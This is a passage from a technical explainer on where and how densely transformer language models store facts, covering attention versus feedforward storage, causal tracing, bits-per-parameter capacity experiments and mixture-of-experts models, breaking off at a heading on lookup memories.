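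These conditions can favour the feedforward layer, because storage in attention requires a width at least as large as the number of possible answers to any one relation. For 16,384 books by different authors, attention would need a width of at least about 16,384, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the feedforward layer that Garcia and colleagues trained stored the same number of facts at a width of 256. However, the feedforward construction needs at least as many neurons as there are facts with the same answer, which is a problem for relations like "native language", where many subjects share one answer.

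Nichani and colleagues then trained small one-block transformers of many shapes. The number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total number of parameters, whichever layers they were in. On a set of 1,024 facts, models with fewer feedforward weights and more attention weights still had almost perfect accuracy, as long as attention was large enough to find the subject and relation. When Garcia and colleagues dropped the test with replaced facts and counted only accuracy on the training facts, the same number of parameters held 2 to 8 times as many facts. They attribute the increase to attention storing some of the facts.

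In principle, then, transformers do not have to store facts in feedforward layers. If every weight stored the same amount, these layers would still hold most facts because they have most of the weights in each block. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained language models divide their facts this way.

### Where trained models keep facts

Most of the evidence comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers give a model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and add noise to the embedding of "France" so that the model no longer predicts "Paris". They then restore the original output of one layer at one token and measure how much the probability of "Paris" recovers.

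In GPT models, restoring feedforward layers in the early and middle blocks at the subject's last token had the largest effect. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in four newer models, two of which, LLaDA and Dream, generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. In all four, attention mattered mainly in later blocks, at the answer's position. This fits a process in which feedforward layers add facts to the subject's stream and attention later moves the relevant one to the answer's position. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) describes a related test on 100 entities, in which disabling feedforward layers reduced the traced effect much more than disabling attention.

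The pattern is less clear in Qwen models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 facts in each of several small models. GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B followed the usual pattern, but in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, restoring early attention layers had a larger effect than restoring feedforward layers. The diffusion-model study also found an early contribution from attention in Qwen and in Dream, which was initialised from Qwen, but the feedforward layers contributed more in both.

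Choe and colleagues got conflicting results from their tests. When they restored a block's output but kept attention in its corrupted state, the effect barely fell in the Qwen models. They concluded that this test did not suppress attention enough, so they instead set the output of five consecutive attention or feedforward layers to zero at the last subject token. In this test, attention again mattered more than the feedforward layers in the Qwen models.

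Even so, the result does not show that Qwen's attention weights store the facts. Early attention also combines the tokens of a name, such as "Golden Gate" and "bridge". Without that step, the feedforward layers would receive the wrong key and could not supply the fact even if they stored it. Causal tracing has the same limitation for feedforward layers. Restoring a layer's output shows that the output carries useful information, but not which weights the information came from.

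Searching for a single location for each fact may be a mistake. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of blocks that a model needs to recall a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only selected blocks process Merkel's name. For the blocks in between, they used activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped blocks. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several blocks, often with gaps between them, and the process usually finished in the early to middle part of the model.

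For most facts, Hochman and colleagues also found at least one other set of blocks that was enough to recall the fact. These alternatives were longer and extended deeper into the model than the route the model normally uses. This may help explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that the best place to edit a fact is often not where causal tracing locates it. An edit can succeed by changing any step the model needs, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Because Hochman and colleagues kept or skipped whole blocks, their experiment cannot separate the roles of attention and feedforward layers.

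Redundancy could reduce how many facts a model can store. The *F* log *F* law counts each fact once, but if the alternative routes rely on separate copies of a fact, each extra copy takes up weights that could have held a different fact. The reduction would be small if the routes share most of their weights.

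## How many bits each parameter holds in trained models

Researchers can measure how much information a trained model stores without knowing where it stores each fact or how many copies of the fact it contains. They need to know exactly how much information the training data contains, so they generate the data at random.

### Measuring stored information

Suppose every training example is a string of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Writing down one token takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, so a whole string takes 704 bits. With a model that gives the right token probability *p*, a compression method called arithmetic coding can write the token in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is the model's loss on that token. If training lowers the average loss from 11 bits per token to 1, the model has stored 10 bits per token, or 640 bits per string. In general,

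stored bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model,

summed over the training data. As in Liu's test with random labels, the data has no patterns to learn, so any saving comes from memorisation.

To measure a model's capacity, researchers train it on larger and larger datasets. The number of bits it stores rises with dataset size, then levels off. Dividing the highest value by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter, which cannot exceed the number of bits in each weight. Training may not find the best possible weights, so every measured value is a lower bound on what the architecture could hold.

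### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this method to facts written in ordinary English. They invented up to 20 million people and chose each person's attributes from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. Each person's attributes therefore contain 47.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the product of these numbers. Each attribute had 50 sentence templates, and the sentences came in random order, so the same biography text almost never appeared twice in training.

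Only the tokens that carry facts count towards the total. Each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits of information, so a model whose loss on them adds up to 10 bits has stored 37.6 bits. Names count too, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. With 10 million people, names add log₂(160 million / 10 million) = 4 bits per person.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies, showing them each fact 1,000 times. At every dataset size, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. When a dataset required 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the models learned it almost perfectly. Depth and width made little difference as long as a model had at least two layers. The result also held when random ID codes replaced the biographies, with 1 to 50 attributes per person and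 10 to 10,000 options for each part of a code.

The models could also use what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each model to answer questions such as "What is Anya's birthday?" about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models answered nearly as accurately as they had completed the original biographies. Accuracy was noticeably lower, by a factor of 1.2, only for models right at the capacity limit.

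### Exposures and other text

With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact, in any wording. A single pass through a large collection of web pages may include a million exposures to a famous fact and only one to an obscure fact, so a model trained on such text would store different facts at very different rates.

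Other text in the training data can reduce storage much further. In one set of experiments, one eighth of the tokens came from the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li tested. The rest described 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average. After 100 exposures, storage of the tested facts was as much as 20 times lower than without the extra text. Even after 1,000 exposures, storage was 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without the extra text.

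The extra text did no harm when it repeated facts about only 1,000 people. Marking the useful biographies with a special token cut the loss of storage at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and after 300 exposures the models stored as much as they had after 100 exposures without the extra text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a website's name at the start of each of its pages could have a similar effect, since a model could learn which sites are worth remembering.

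### Rounding the weights

The biography models were trained with 16-bit numbers. Rounding their weights to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on what they had stored, even for models at the 2-bit limit. Models at that limit therefore used a quarter of the 8 bits available in each weight. Rounding to 4 bits reduced storage to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

Four-bit weights have room for 2 bits of facts, so this loss does not show that 4-bit models are limited to 0.7 bits per parameter. The rounding method may have destroyed information that the model would have stored differently if it had been trained with 4-bit weights from the start. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need the lower precision during training.

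### Smaller or missing feedforward layers

Allen-Zhu and Li then shrank the feedforward layers to a quarter of their usual size in some models and removed them completely in others. After 1,000 exposures, both kinds of model still stored about 2 bits per parameter. This is strong evidence that attention weights can store facts about as densely as feedforward weights.

Removing the feedforward layers still lowers the model's total capacity, because a standard block keeps only a third of its weights. The result does not show how a model with both attention and feedforward layers divides facts between them, since attention may store more when the feedforward layers are missing.

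Feedforward layers seem to make learning faster. With 100 exposures, removing them reduced the bits per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, while shrinking them to a quarter of their size had a negligible effect. After the same number of exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as models with gated layers, and replacing the gated layers with plain ones closed most of the gap. The gated layers were less stable in training, but they caught up by 1,000 exposures. Shazeer had found that gated layers gave a lower loss, so a layer that predicts text better may still be slower to learn rare facts.

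Facts also do not seem to divide neatly among the blocks. Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last of *L* blocks from a nearly full model could destroy much more than 1/*L* of its knowledge, but they omit the details of the experiment. The result would fit Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts need several blocks, though later blocks may also be needed just to read out what earlier ones store.

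### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used the random 64-token strings described above and measured a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in GPT-style models. The conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate. One model with eight layers, a width of 256 and 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for 35,700 complete strings.

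Morris and colleagues studied models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but measured capacity only in models with about 100,000 to 20 million. They used the largest models to test their predictions of whether someone can tell that a passage was in the training data. Applying the 3.6-bit figure to any model of practical size is therefore an extrapolation.

Models trained in 16-bit precision stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter within the tested range, with an average of 3.51. Training in 32-bit precision raised the average to 3.83, so doubling the number of bits in each weight increased storage by only 9%. Along with the 8-bit result for biographies, this suggests that at ordinary precisions something other than the number of bits per weight limits how much a model stores.

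Training time limited some of the runs. In each run, the model trained on about 2 billion strings, counting repeats, so each string appeared about 512 times in a dataset of 4 million and 256 times in one of 8 million. One model stored about 18% less on the first of these datasets and about 45% less on the second than it did on smaller ones. Morris and colleagues expect that it would have kept approaching the same capacity with more training.

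### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Real text is harder to measure because a model can predict much of it without having memorised it. A model that has learned arithmetic, for example, can complete "2¹⁰⁰ =" without having seen the answer. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that represents what a model can learn about text in general:

memorised bits = log₂ max(*p*, *q*) − log₂ *q*,

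where *p* is the probability that the trained model gives to a passage and *q* is the probability from the reference model. Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150. The trained model has then memorised 50 bits of that passage. If it needs 220 bits, the formula gives zero, because the reference model alone does better.

For random strings, the reference is the formula that generated them, so everything the model has learned counts as memorised. For web text, Morris and colleagues used either a model of the same size trained on the full dataset or a larger model with a lower loss. The amount of memorisation measured depends on this choice, because with a weak reference, some of the model's general ability to predict text is counted as memorisation. The 3.6-bit estimate avoids this problem because it comes from the random strings.

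### Smaller networks

In Liu's experiments with random labels, a network with one layer of hidden neurons stored 2.4 bits per parameter. A purely linear model stored only 1 bit per parameter, so the extra weights alone don't account for the storage gained by adding hidden neurons. SiLU (also called Swish) and squared ReLU both stored more than plain ReLU. These are informal results from very small networks, and Liu notes that a lower learning rate would have produced cleaner plateaus. He has no explanation for the 2.4 figure.

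*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with storage growing by 0.785 bits for each added parameter. Song and Ye measured how much their models could memorise in order to study when grokking happens. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and only later learns a rule that works on new ones. They trained two-layer transformers, with widths of 10 to 22 and about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, to match random labels to random four-token inputs.

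They describe this as the storage their models achieved and do not claim it is an upper limit. They also trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero, and strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Both discourage memorisation. Their weight decay was at least 50 times as large as any that Allen-Zhu and Li used for the GPT-2 models with 1,000 exposures, which had no dropout.

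Song and Ye also measured how long memorisation takes. In their fit, memorising a dataset takes about 37 passes when it fills 10% of the model's measured capacity and about 3,100 when it fills 50%. A model close to its limit may therefore appear to have reached it only because training stopped too early.

### An apparent exception

One recent result seems to contradict all these figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the width a transformer needs to memorise a set of facts grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If this held generally, a modest increase in a model's size would let it store far more facts.

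Their facts are random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). Each entity and each relation has its own token, and the model must name the third item when given the first two. The main experiment used one-layer models, three relations and 45 to 49,920 facts. For each dataset, Basareh and colleagues searched for the narrowest model that got every fact right, with up to 40,000 exposures and an extensive search for good training settings. The results fit the formula

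minimum width = 2.756 ln(*F* + 80.6) − 10.09,

where *F* is the number of facts. The measured width rose from 3.3 to 19 while the number of facts grew more than a thousandfold. A statistical test rejected linear growth and power laws but not the logarithmic formula. Only the largest datasets separated it from a power law, which the test still allowed for up to 6,240 facts.

The largest dataset contains about 700,000 bits, and the block that goes with it has only 4,617 parameters. If the block stored all of this information, it would hold 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, the only other place it could be stored. Every new entity adds a row to this table, which at the largest size contains 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues include the table's parameters, the models store between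 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets, and the value levels off as the datasets grow. This is consistent with the counting limit and close to the figure from the biographies.

The table can also explain the logarithm. In the largest dataset, each entity is the subject of three facts, and each fact is a choice among 16,640 entities, which takes 14 bits. At 2.2 bits per parameter, storing the 42 bits for one entity takes a row of about 19 numbers, which matches the width found in the experiment. Doubling the number of entities doubles the number of rows but adds only one bit to each fact, so each row grows only slightly.

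In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, each row had to supply a single 13-bit fact, and a width of 6 was enough. With 144 entities and 64 relations, the table had far fewer rows, and the required width rose to 46. Counting all parameters gives about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

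A block based on OLMo 3 memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, compared with a width of 14 for GPT-2. By a rough count, the OLMo-based block stored about 5.3 bits per parameter if the input and output share one embedding table, or 2.7 if they use separate tables. It is still unclear how much the architecture can raise the limit in such small models.

Language models have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens, so learning about a new person adds no new row of parameters. The logarithmic formula does not apply to these models, and Basareh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how width grows when the table has a fixed size. Their experiment therefore gives little support to their suggestion that large language models may hold substantially more than earlier estimates indicate.

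Kajitsuka and Sato proved that a transformer can memorise *F* labels with only about √*F* parameters, up to logarithmic factors. By the counting argument, the parameters must then become more precise as *F* grows. For a million yes-or-no labels, 1,000 parameters would each have to hold about 1,000 bits.

### Why the figures differ

| Experiment | Data | Parameters | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
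|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 100,000 to 20 million | 256 to over 100,000 | About 3.6 |
| Liu, one hidden layer | Random labels | A few thousand | Not fixed | 2.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, 1,560 or more | About 7,000 to 320,000 | Up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 1 million to 500 million | 1,000 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 1 million to 500 million | 100 | About 1 |
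| Song and Ye | Random labels | 5,500 to 21,000 | Up to 5,000 | 0.785 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things as stored. A model trained on biographies must also learn English sentences, which takes up weights but isn't counted in the total, whereas random strings contain only the information being measured. Morris and colleagues also count partial knowledge of a string, while Basareh and colleagues require every answer to be right. A model that must recall everything perfectly should store fewer bits per parameter, just as the biography models became unreliable between 1.8 and 2.3 bits per parameter.

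The measured bits per parameter also depend on which parameters researchers count. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the embeddings of tokens that never occur in their data, which reduces the smallest standard GPT-2 model from 124 million parameters to 88 million. If they had counted the unused embeddings, a model of that size would appear to store 1.4 bits per parameter instead of 2.

Training settings can matter as much as the data. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly with the 0.75 power of the number of facts instead of logarithmically. They also found that random batches sometimes caused sudden jumps in the loss, and that using every fact in every update let much narrower models succeed. No experiment has varied all these factors together, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 0.785 and 3.6 each one explains.

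Theory gives a value in the same range. The *F* log *F* construction stores about 0.5 bits per weight if we set its unknown constant to 1.

### From 7 billion parameters to facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters stores 14 billion bits. Each invented person takes 47.6 bits, so the model could store 294 million of them, or about 1.8 billion separate attributes. The number depends heavily on the kind of fact. A fact with a million equally likely answers takes 20 bits, so the model could store about 700 million of those.

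The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The 2-bit figure must hold for a model 14 times as large as any that Allen-Zhu and Li tested.
- The facts must be independent and their possible answers equally likely. Predictable facts take fewer bits, so the model could store more of them.
- The model must use its whole capacity for these facts and none for grammar, reasoning or other text.
- Names must cost nothing to store. If the people came from a pool of names 1,000 times as large as their number, each name would add about 10 bits and the total would fall to 243 million people.
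- Training must show every fact about 1,000 times.

The last assumption requires a lot of training data. A biography has about 70 tokens, so showing a model 294 million biographies 1,000 times each would take about 20 trillion tokens, more than the 15 trillion tokens of all kinds of text that Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

Under less favourable conditions, the same calculation gives much smaller numbers:

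| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Bits stored | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 billion | 294 million |
| 1,000 exposures, then rounding to 4 bits | 0.7 | 4.9 billion | 103 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion | 147 million |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths other biographies | As low as 0.05 | 350 million | 7 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate contain about 20.5 billion words in total. If so, a word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average, but they did not measure this.

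At 2 bits per weight, the 4.3 billion feedforward weights of OLMo 2 7B could hold the attributes of about 180 million people, if the bits are spread evenly over the weights.

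## What one forward pass can use, and what sparse models add

To complete a sentence about one person, a model doesn't need the facts about 180 million others. A dense model still uses all its feedforward weights in every forward pass, the computation that takes a token through all the blocks. A mixture of experts uses only some of its feedforward weights for each token, so it can have many more weights for the same amount of computation.

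### Stored, multiplied and transmitted information

At 2 bits per parameter, a plain layer with *d* = 4,096 stores 268 million bits. Its output is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which can carry at most 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The layer therefore stores 4,096 times as much as it can output for one token, and interference further reduces the usable part of the vector.

The limit is much tighter at the end of the model, where one vector of *d* numbers determines the next token. One token from Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936 conveys at most about 17 bits, so a model needs many tokens to output much of what it stores.

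A dense associative memory needs all its weights for every token, because the irrelevant facts share their weights with the relevant one. This is true even though each irrelevant fact has little effect on the output. In the gated layer with room for about 3 million facts, a fact whose key does not match the input typically changes the score of a wrong answer by only 0.00015, compared with a signal of 1 from the matching fact. To save computation, designers have to put different facts in different groups of weights and give the model a way to find the right group that itself takes little computation.

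### A mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture of experts has *E* small feedforward layers, the experts, in place of one large one. For each token, the layer works as follows:

1. A router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score.
2. The router keeps the *k* highest scores and converts them into positive weights.
3. Each of the *k* chosen experts processes the token's vector.
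4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

As a formula, the output is

MoE(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) · FFNᵢ(x),

where pᵢ is the weight of expert *i*, which is zero for every expert that the router did not choose. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and *k* is 2. The usual exponential formula turns the two highest scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's, and the other two experts do not run at all.

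An unchosen expert can therefore affect the layer's output for that token only if it processed an earlier token, in which case attention may already have carried some of its output into the current token's stream.

The choice of experts also carries up to 48.5 bits of information when the router picks 8 experts out of 256, since there are about 410 trillion possible choices and log₂ of that number is 48.5. The router computes the choice from the token's vector and the router's matrix, so the layer doesn't need to read the unchosen experts' weights to make it.

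Left to itself, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, describe the usual remedy, which is to add a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = *E* · Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert *i*, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With one expert per token, the penalty is 1 if all experts have the same fᵢ and the same Pᵢ, and *E* if the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, and tokens over the limit may skip the layer. In one set of experiments, never letting tokens skip the layer gave a small but consistent improvement.

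### Operations and memory

The number of active parameters is

active = total − blocks × (*E* − *k*) × weights per expert.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes MoE-27B, a DeepSeek model with 26.7 billion parameters in 30 blocks. In each block, a router picks 6 of 72 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token. Each expert has about 11.2 million weights, so the 66 unchosen experts in each block add up to 22.2 billion weights over the whole model. That leaves 4.5 billion parameters to process each token, or 3.8 billion without the embedding tables.

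At two operations per active parameter, MoE-27B needs about 7.6 billion operations per token, compared with about 53 billion for a dense model with the same total number of parameters. A model with 1 trillion total and 50 billion active parameters would need 100 billion operations per token instead of 2 trillion. It would still need 2 trillion bytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, because the next token might use any expert.

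Reading these weights from memory also takes time. To spread the cost, providers process tokens from many users' texts together in a batch and read each weight once for all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the times for a dense model with *N* parameters and a batch of *b* tokens on one chip:

reading time = bytes per weight × *N* / bytes read per second

arithmetic time = 2*Nb* / operations per second

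The chip can read weights and calculate at the same time, so the slower process determines the total time. If a chip reads 3 trillion bytes per second, performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, and uses 16-bit weights, the two processes take equally long at a batch of about 330 tokens. In a smaller batch, the chip spends part of its time waiting for weights.

In a mixture of experts, the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, but the chip must read every expert that at least one token in the batch uses. If each token uses one expert in 16 and routing is even, a batch of b tokens uses a fraction 1 − (15/16)ᵇ of the experts, which is 6% for one token, 64% for 16 tokens and 98% for 64 tokens. A large batch requires reading nearly all the weights, while each expert processes only a small share of the tokens. For the model with 20 times as many total as active parameters,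 Erdil's times for arithmetic and for reading weights would be equal only at a batch of about 6,700 tokens. A mixture of experts needs much less arithmetic than a dense model of the same total size, but it needs just as much memory and reads fewer weights only when the batch is small.

### Facts in inactive experts

In theory, storage should depend on the total number of parameters. Suppose a layer divides *F* facts evenly among *E* experts, and the router always sends a key to the expert that holds its fact. Each expert then stores *F*/*E* facts, which interfere only with one another. By the *F* log *F* law, each expert needs about 1/*E* of the weights that a dense layer would need for all the facts, so the experts together need about as many weights as the dense layer.

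In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for memorising *n* random yes-or-no labels with a one-layer transformer. Up to logarithmic factors, *n* + *Ed* total parameters are enough, with *n*/*E* + *Ed* of them active. The *n*/*E* term is one expert's share of the labels, and *Ed* is the size of the router. Adding experts reduces the first term but increases the second. For 100 million labels and a width *d* of 4,096, the number of experts *E* that minimises active parameters is about 156. Ignoring constants, the model then has 101 million parameters, of which 1.3 million are active. A dense model would need about 100 million parameters and use all of them for every token.

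Trained models come close to this. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each feedforward layer of GPT-2 with 32 experts, each with *d* hidden neurons, and trained the models on their invented biographies. With one expert per token, a block uses 6*d*² of its 68*d*² weights, or one in 11.3. After 1,000 exposures, dense models stored only 1.3 times as many bits per total parameter as these sparse models, and after 100 exposures they stored 1.5 times as many.

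Dense models store 2 bits per parameter. Sparse models store less by a factor of 1.3, which is about 1.5 bits per total parameter, or 17 bits per active parameter. A 16-bit number cannot hold 17 bits, so the facts cannot all be in the weights that any one token uses. Some of the remaining loss may occur because the router sends the same name to different experts in different sentences, so several experts have to store the same facts, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this.

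Jelassi and colleagues had models memorise phone books of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. They recorded the largest phone book for which each model got at least 90% of the numbers right. This size depended on the total number of parameters, even when the router picked only 2 of 64 experts. One sparse model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model ten times that size.

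Evidence from large public models is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers, from well-known facts to the founding years of obscure institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameter count explained 41%. Across 93 dense and mixture-of-experts models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, total parameter count explained 91%. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in total parameters. Newer models were not measurably more accurate than older models of the same size, although smaller models have been catching up quickly on reasoning tests.

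These models also differ in their training data, and models with more total parameters often have more active ones too, so the probes cannot isolate either effect. Li also dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This would tend to strengthen the relation between accuracy and size, though it doesn't obviously favour total over active parameters. Li's estimates of individual models' sizes from their accuracy were also rough, with a 90% interval that extended about a factor of 3 in each direction.

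### Reasoning and active parameters

Inactive experts are less useful when a task requires the model to combine a lot of information from its input. Jelassi and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that reads the connections of a graph and must determine whether two points share a neighbour. Attention has to compress the relevant connections into the token's vector before any expert can process them, so the required width grows almost in proportion to the number of points in the graph. Adding experts does not reduce this width, because the proof allows any function after attention, and no function can recover connections missing from the vector.

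A dense model can solve this problem if its width equals the number of points. With the same total number of parameters, a model with 64 experts would have an eighth of that width. The theorem does not cover deeper models, which can gather information in several steps, but 12-layer models gave a similar result in an experiment where they had to find the shortest path between two points in graphs of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

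Jelassi and colleagues then trained 20-layer models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. On questions about world knowledge, mixtures of experts matched dense models with the same total number of parameters. They did worse than these dense models on commonsense and mathematics, where adding active parameters helped more than adding experts. When a mixture of experts and a dense model had the same loss on held-out text, the mixture of experts did better on world knowledge and about equally well on reasoning, so models with the same loss can have different abilities.

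In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) also found that among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned more accurately. Memorisation kept improving as total parameters increased, but reasoning was best at an intermediate number of training tokens per parameter. Adding experts without adding data can therefore move a model away from the best ratio for reasoning.

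Inactive parameters may still help with reasoning. Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared MoE-27B with a dense model that had the same 3.8 billion active parameters and was trained on the same 262 billion tokens. MoE-27B scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 33.0 for the dense model, and 58.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 35.5.

The two sets of results come from different comparisons. Jelassi and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters and found that experts are a poor substitute for active parameters in reasoning. Cheng, Tian and colleagues fixed the number of active parameters and found that adding experts can greatly improve reasoning. They did not train a dense model with 27 billion parameters, which might have scored even higher on mathematics.

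### The number and size of experts

Li, Rothermel and colleagues ran more than 2,000 training runs to find out how many experts to use and how large to make them. Their models had about 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. They kept the computation per token fixed by halving the size of each expert whenever they doubled the number of experts per token.

For models with at least 50 million active parameters, the loss fell with every increase in the number of inactive parameters. It was still falling when the experts had 128 times as many weights in total as each token used. The smallest models, with 10 million and 20 million active parameters, did worse with experts than without them. A shortage of training data seems to have caused this, because the disadvantage disappeared when they trained on 20 and 5 times as much text, respectively.

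The best size for an expert depended mainly on the number of active parameters. In models with 50 million active parameters, the best experts were a quarter to half as large as the dense layer they replaced, so each token used 2 to 4 of them. With 110 million, the best size was an eighth to a quarter, and with 300 million it was an eighth or less. Increasing the total number of parameters barely changed these sizes, so extra memory is generally better used for more experts than for larger ones. Using a single full-sized expert per token did worse than the trend, possibly because the router then learns about only one expert at a time.

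To check that the gain came from the extra parameters, Li, Rothermel and colleagues also split dense layers into small parts that all processed every token. This increased the loss. Experts that process every token, like the two in each block of MoE-27B, did not help in these experiments and often did harm, but the models tested were much smaller than MoE-27B.

### The active weights that matter

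Even among the active parameters, many have little effect on a given token. In *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) ranked the neurons in each chosen expert by the size of their gate values, Swish(Gx). Most of these values were close to zero. In three existing models, removing the lowest-ranked 60% of the neurons barely changed test scores, and scores dropped substantially only after more than 90% were removed.

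They then trained models that ran only the highest-ranked neurons in each expert. The layer must calculate every gate value before it can rank the neurons, so it always uses all of G, which contains a third of the expert's weights. If it keeps a quarter of the neurons, it also uses a quarter of the other two matrices, which brings the total to half. A model that used half of the active expert weights averaged 45.7 on ten tests, compared with 45.0 for an ordinary mixture of experts and 42.8 when the neurons were chosen at random. The 0.7-point gain over the ordinary mixture is small and varied a lot between tests, so the result mainly shows that the model didn't need the unused half of the weights.

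The neurons that matter for a subject are spread across more than one expert. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, gave six models texts on subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight. Of the top 6.25% of neurons, two sets of texts on the same subject shared 58–74%, and texts on different subjects shared 15–24%.

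In each layer, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons that were important for only one subject. But these experts also contained neurons for other subjects, and the router also sent them tokens from other subjects. A medical text therefore activates many weights that have little to do with medicine, and the number of experts a token uses is a poor measure of how much knowledge the model uses to process it.

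For one token in one layer, the active parameters set an upper limit on the information a model can access, but the output vector sets a much lower one. The eight experts that process a token in MoE-27B could store about 180 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, but their combined output can carry at most 41,000 bits. Over many tokens, the router can select experts throughout the model, so the facts a model can recall depend mainly on its total parameters. Active parameters matter more for how much the model can do with information it has already retrieved or read.

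### Superposition inside experts

If each expert handles fewer features, it may need less superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* by adding experts to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. A router sends each input to one or more experts, and each expert works like a small copy of the original model.

The first comparison was between a dense model with six dimensions and a mixture of three experts with two dimensions each. Of 20 features, the dense model represented 10 and the mixture 8. Any two features could interfere with each other in the dense model, but features in different experts could not, because the router picked only one expert for each input.

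In a larger comparison, all the models had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model represented the most features per dimension, and dividing the dimensions among more experts lowered this number to roughly one. So the experts reduced interference mainly by using less superposition, and did not represent more features with the same total number of parameters.

The dense model also rebuilt its inputs more accurately, although the difference shrank as the number of experts grew. One likely reason is that features in these experiments were active independently. If two active features are in different experts and the router can pick only one expert, the model loses one of the features. In real text, related features often occur together, so a router can send them to the same expert. The toy model therefore probably understates the benefit of routing in language models.

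Routing could also help computation in superposition by reducing noise. In the construction that packs many small networks into one large one, the noise in later layers comes mostly from inactive small networks. A router that keeps most of these off would completely block the noise from those it switches off. Chaudhari and colleagues did not test this, since they studied only how features are represented.

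### Lookup memories

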